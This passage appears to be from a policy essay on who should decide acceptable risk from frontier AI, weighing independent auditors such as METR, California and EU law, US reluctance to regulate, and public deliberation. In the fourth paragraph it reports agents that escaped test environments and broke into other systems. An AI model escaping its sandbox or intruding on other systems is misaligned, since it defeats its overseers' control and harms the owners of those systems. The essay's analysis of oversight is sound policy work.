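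Independent auditors can draw on most of what the company knows, and they have less stake in the result. METR's reviews have found real mistakes, even when the conclusion survived. But auditors see only what the company lets them see, and they may want to be invited back. Like the physicists who reviewed the LHC, they also come from a small community in which many people know one another. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, provides for outside testing only "where appropriate". The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

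In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators, and disclose results and incidents. A company that already does most of these things would lose less from such a law than its less careful rivals would. The details of the proposal therefore deserve scrutiny, but this competitive advantage is hardly a reason to reject it.

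Government regulation could make audits compulsory and take the choice of risk threshold away from the companies. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate body to decide how much risk is acceptable. Laws in California and the EU go some way in this direction, though neither sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*).

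The European Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that escaped test environments and broke into other systems, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters (December 2026). Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests beyond the law's reach (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, the law is weakest at the testing stage, when several of the worst incidents of 2026 occurred.

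The US government has been less willing to regulate. In November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...*. The government can still intervene abruptly. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12 after an export-control order. Regulators everywhere depend on the companies for much of their technical knowledge. A government that wants its own companies to beat a rival country's is also not an outside judge, because it has a stake in the work going ahead.

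Khlaaf and West want the public to decide what risk is acceptable, through elected representatives and open debate. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technical expert's job is only to measure the risk. Khlaaf and West point out that American safety limits for nuclear power came from wide deliberation, even during the Cold War, and that no comparable process has set limits for AI.

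One objection to their proposal is that the public would be setting a limit on something nobody can yet measure. It is also slow. The citizens' board in Cambridge took more than four months to judge one kind of laboratory, even with detailed federal rules to start from, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 ten weeks apart. A citizens' panel could not examine every model at that speed, but it could decide how much risk people should have to bear, and for what benefits. Regulators could then apply its answer to each new release.
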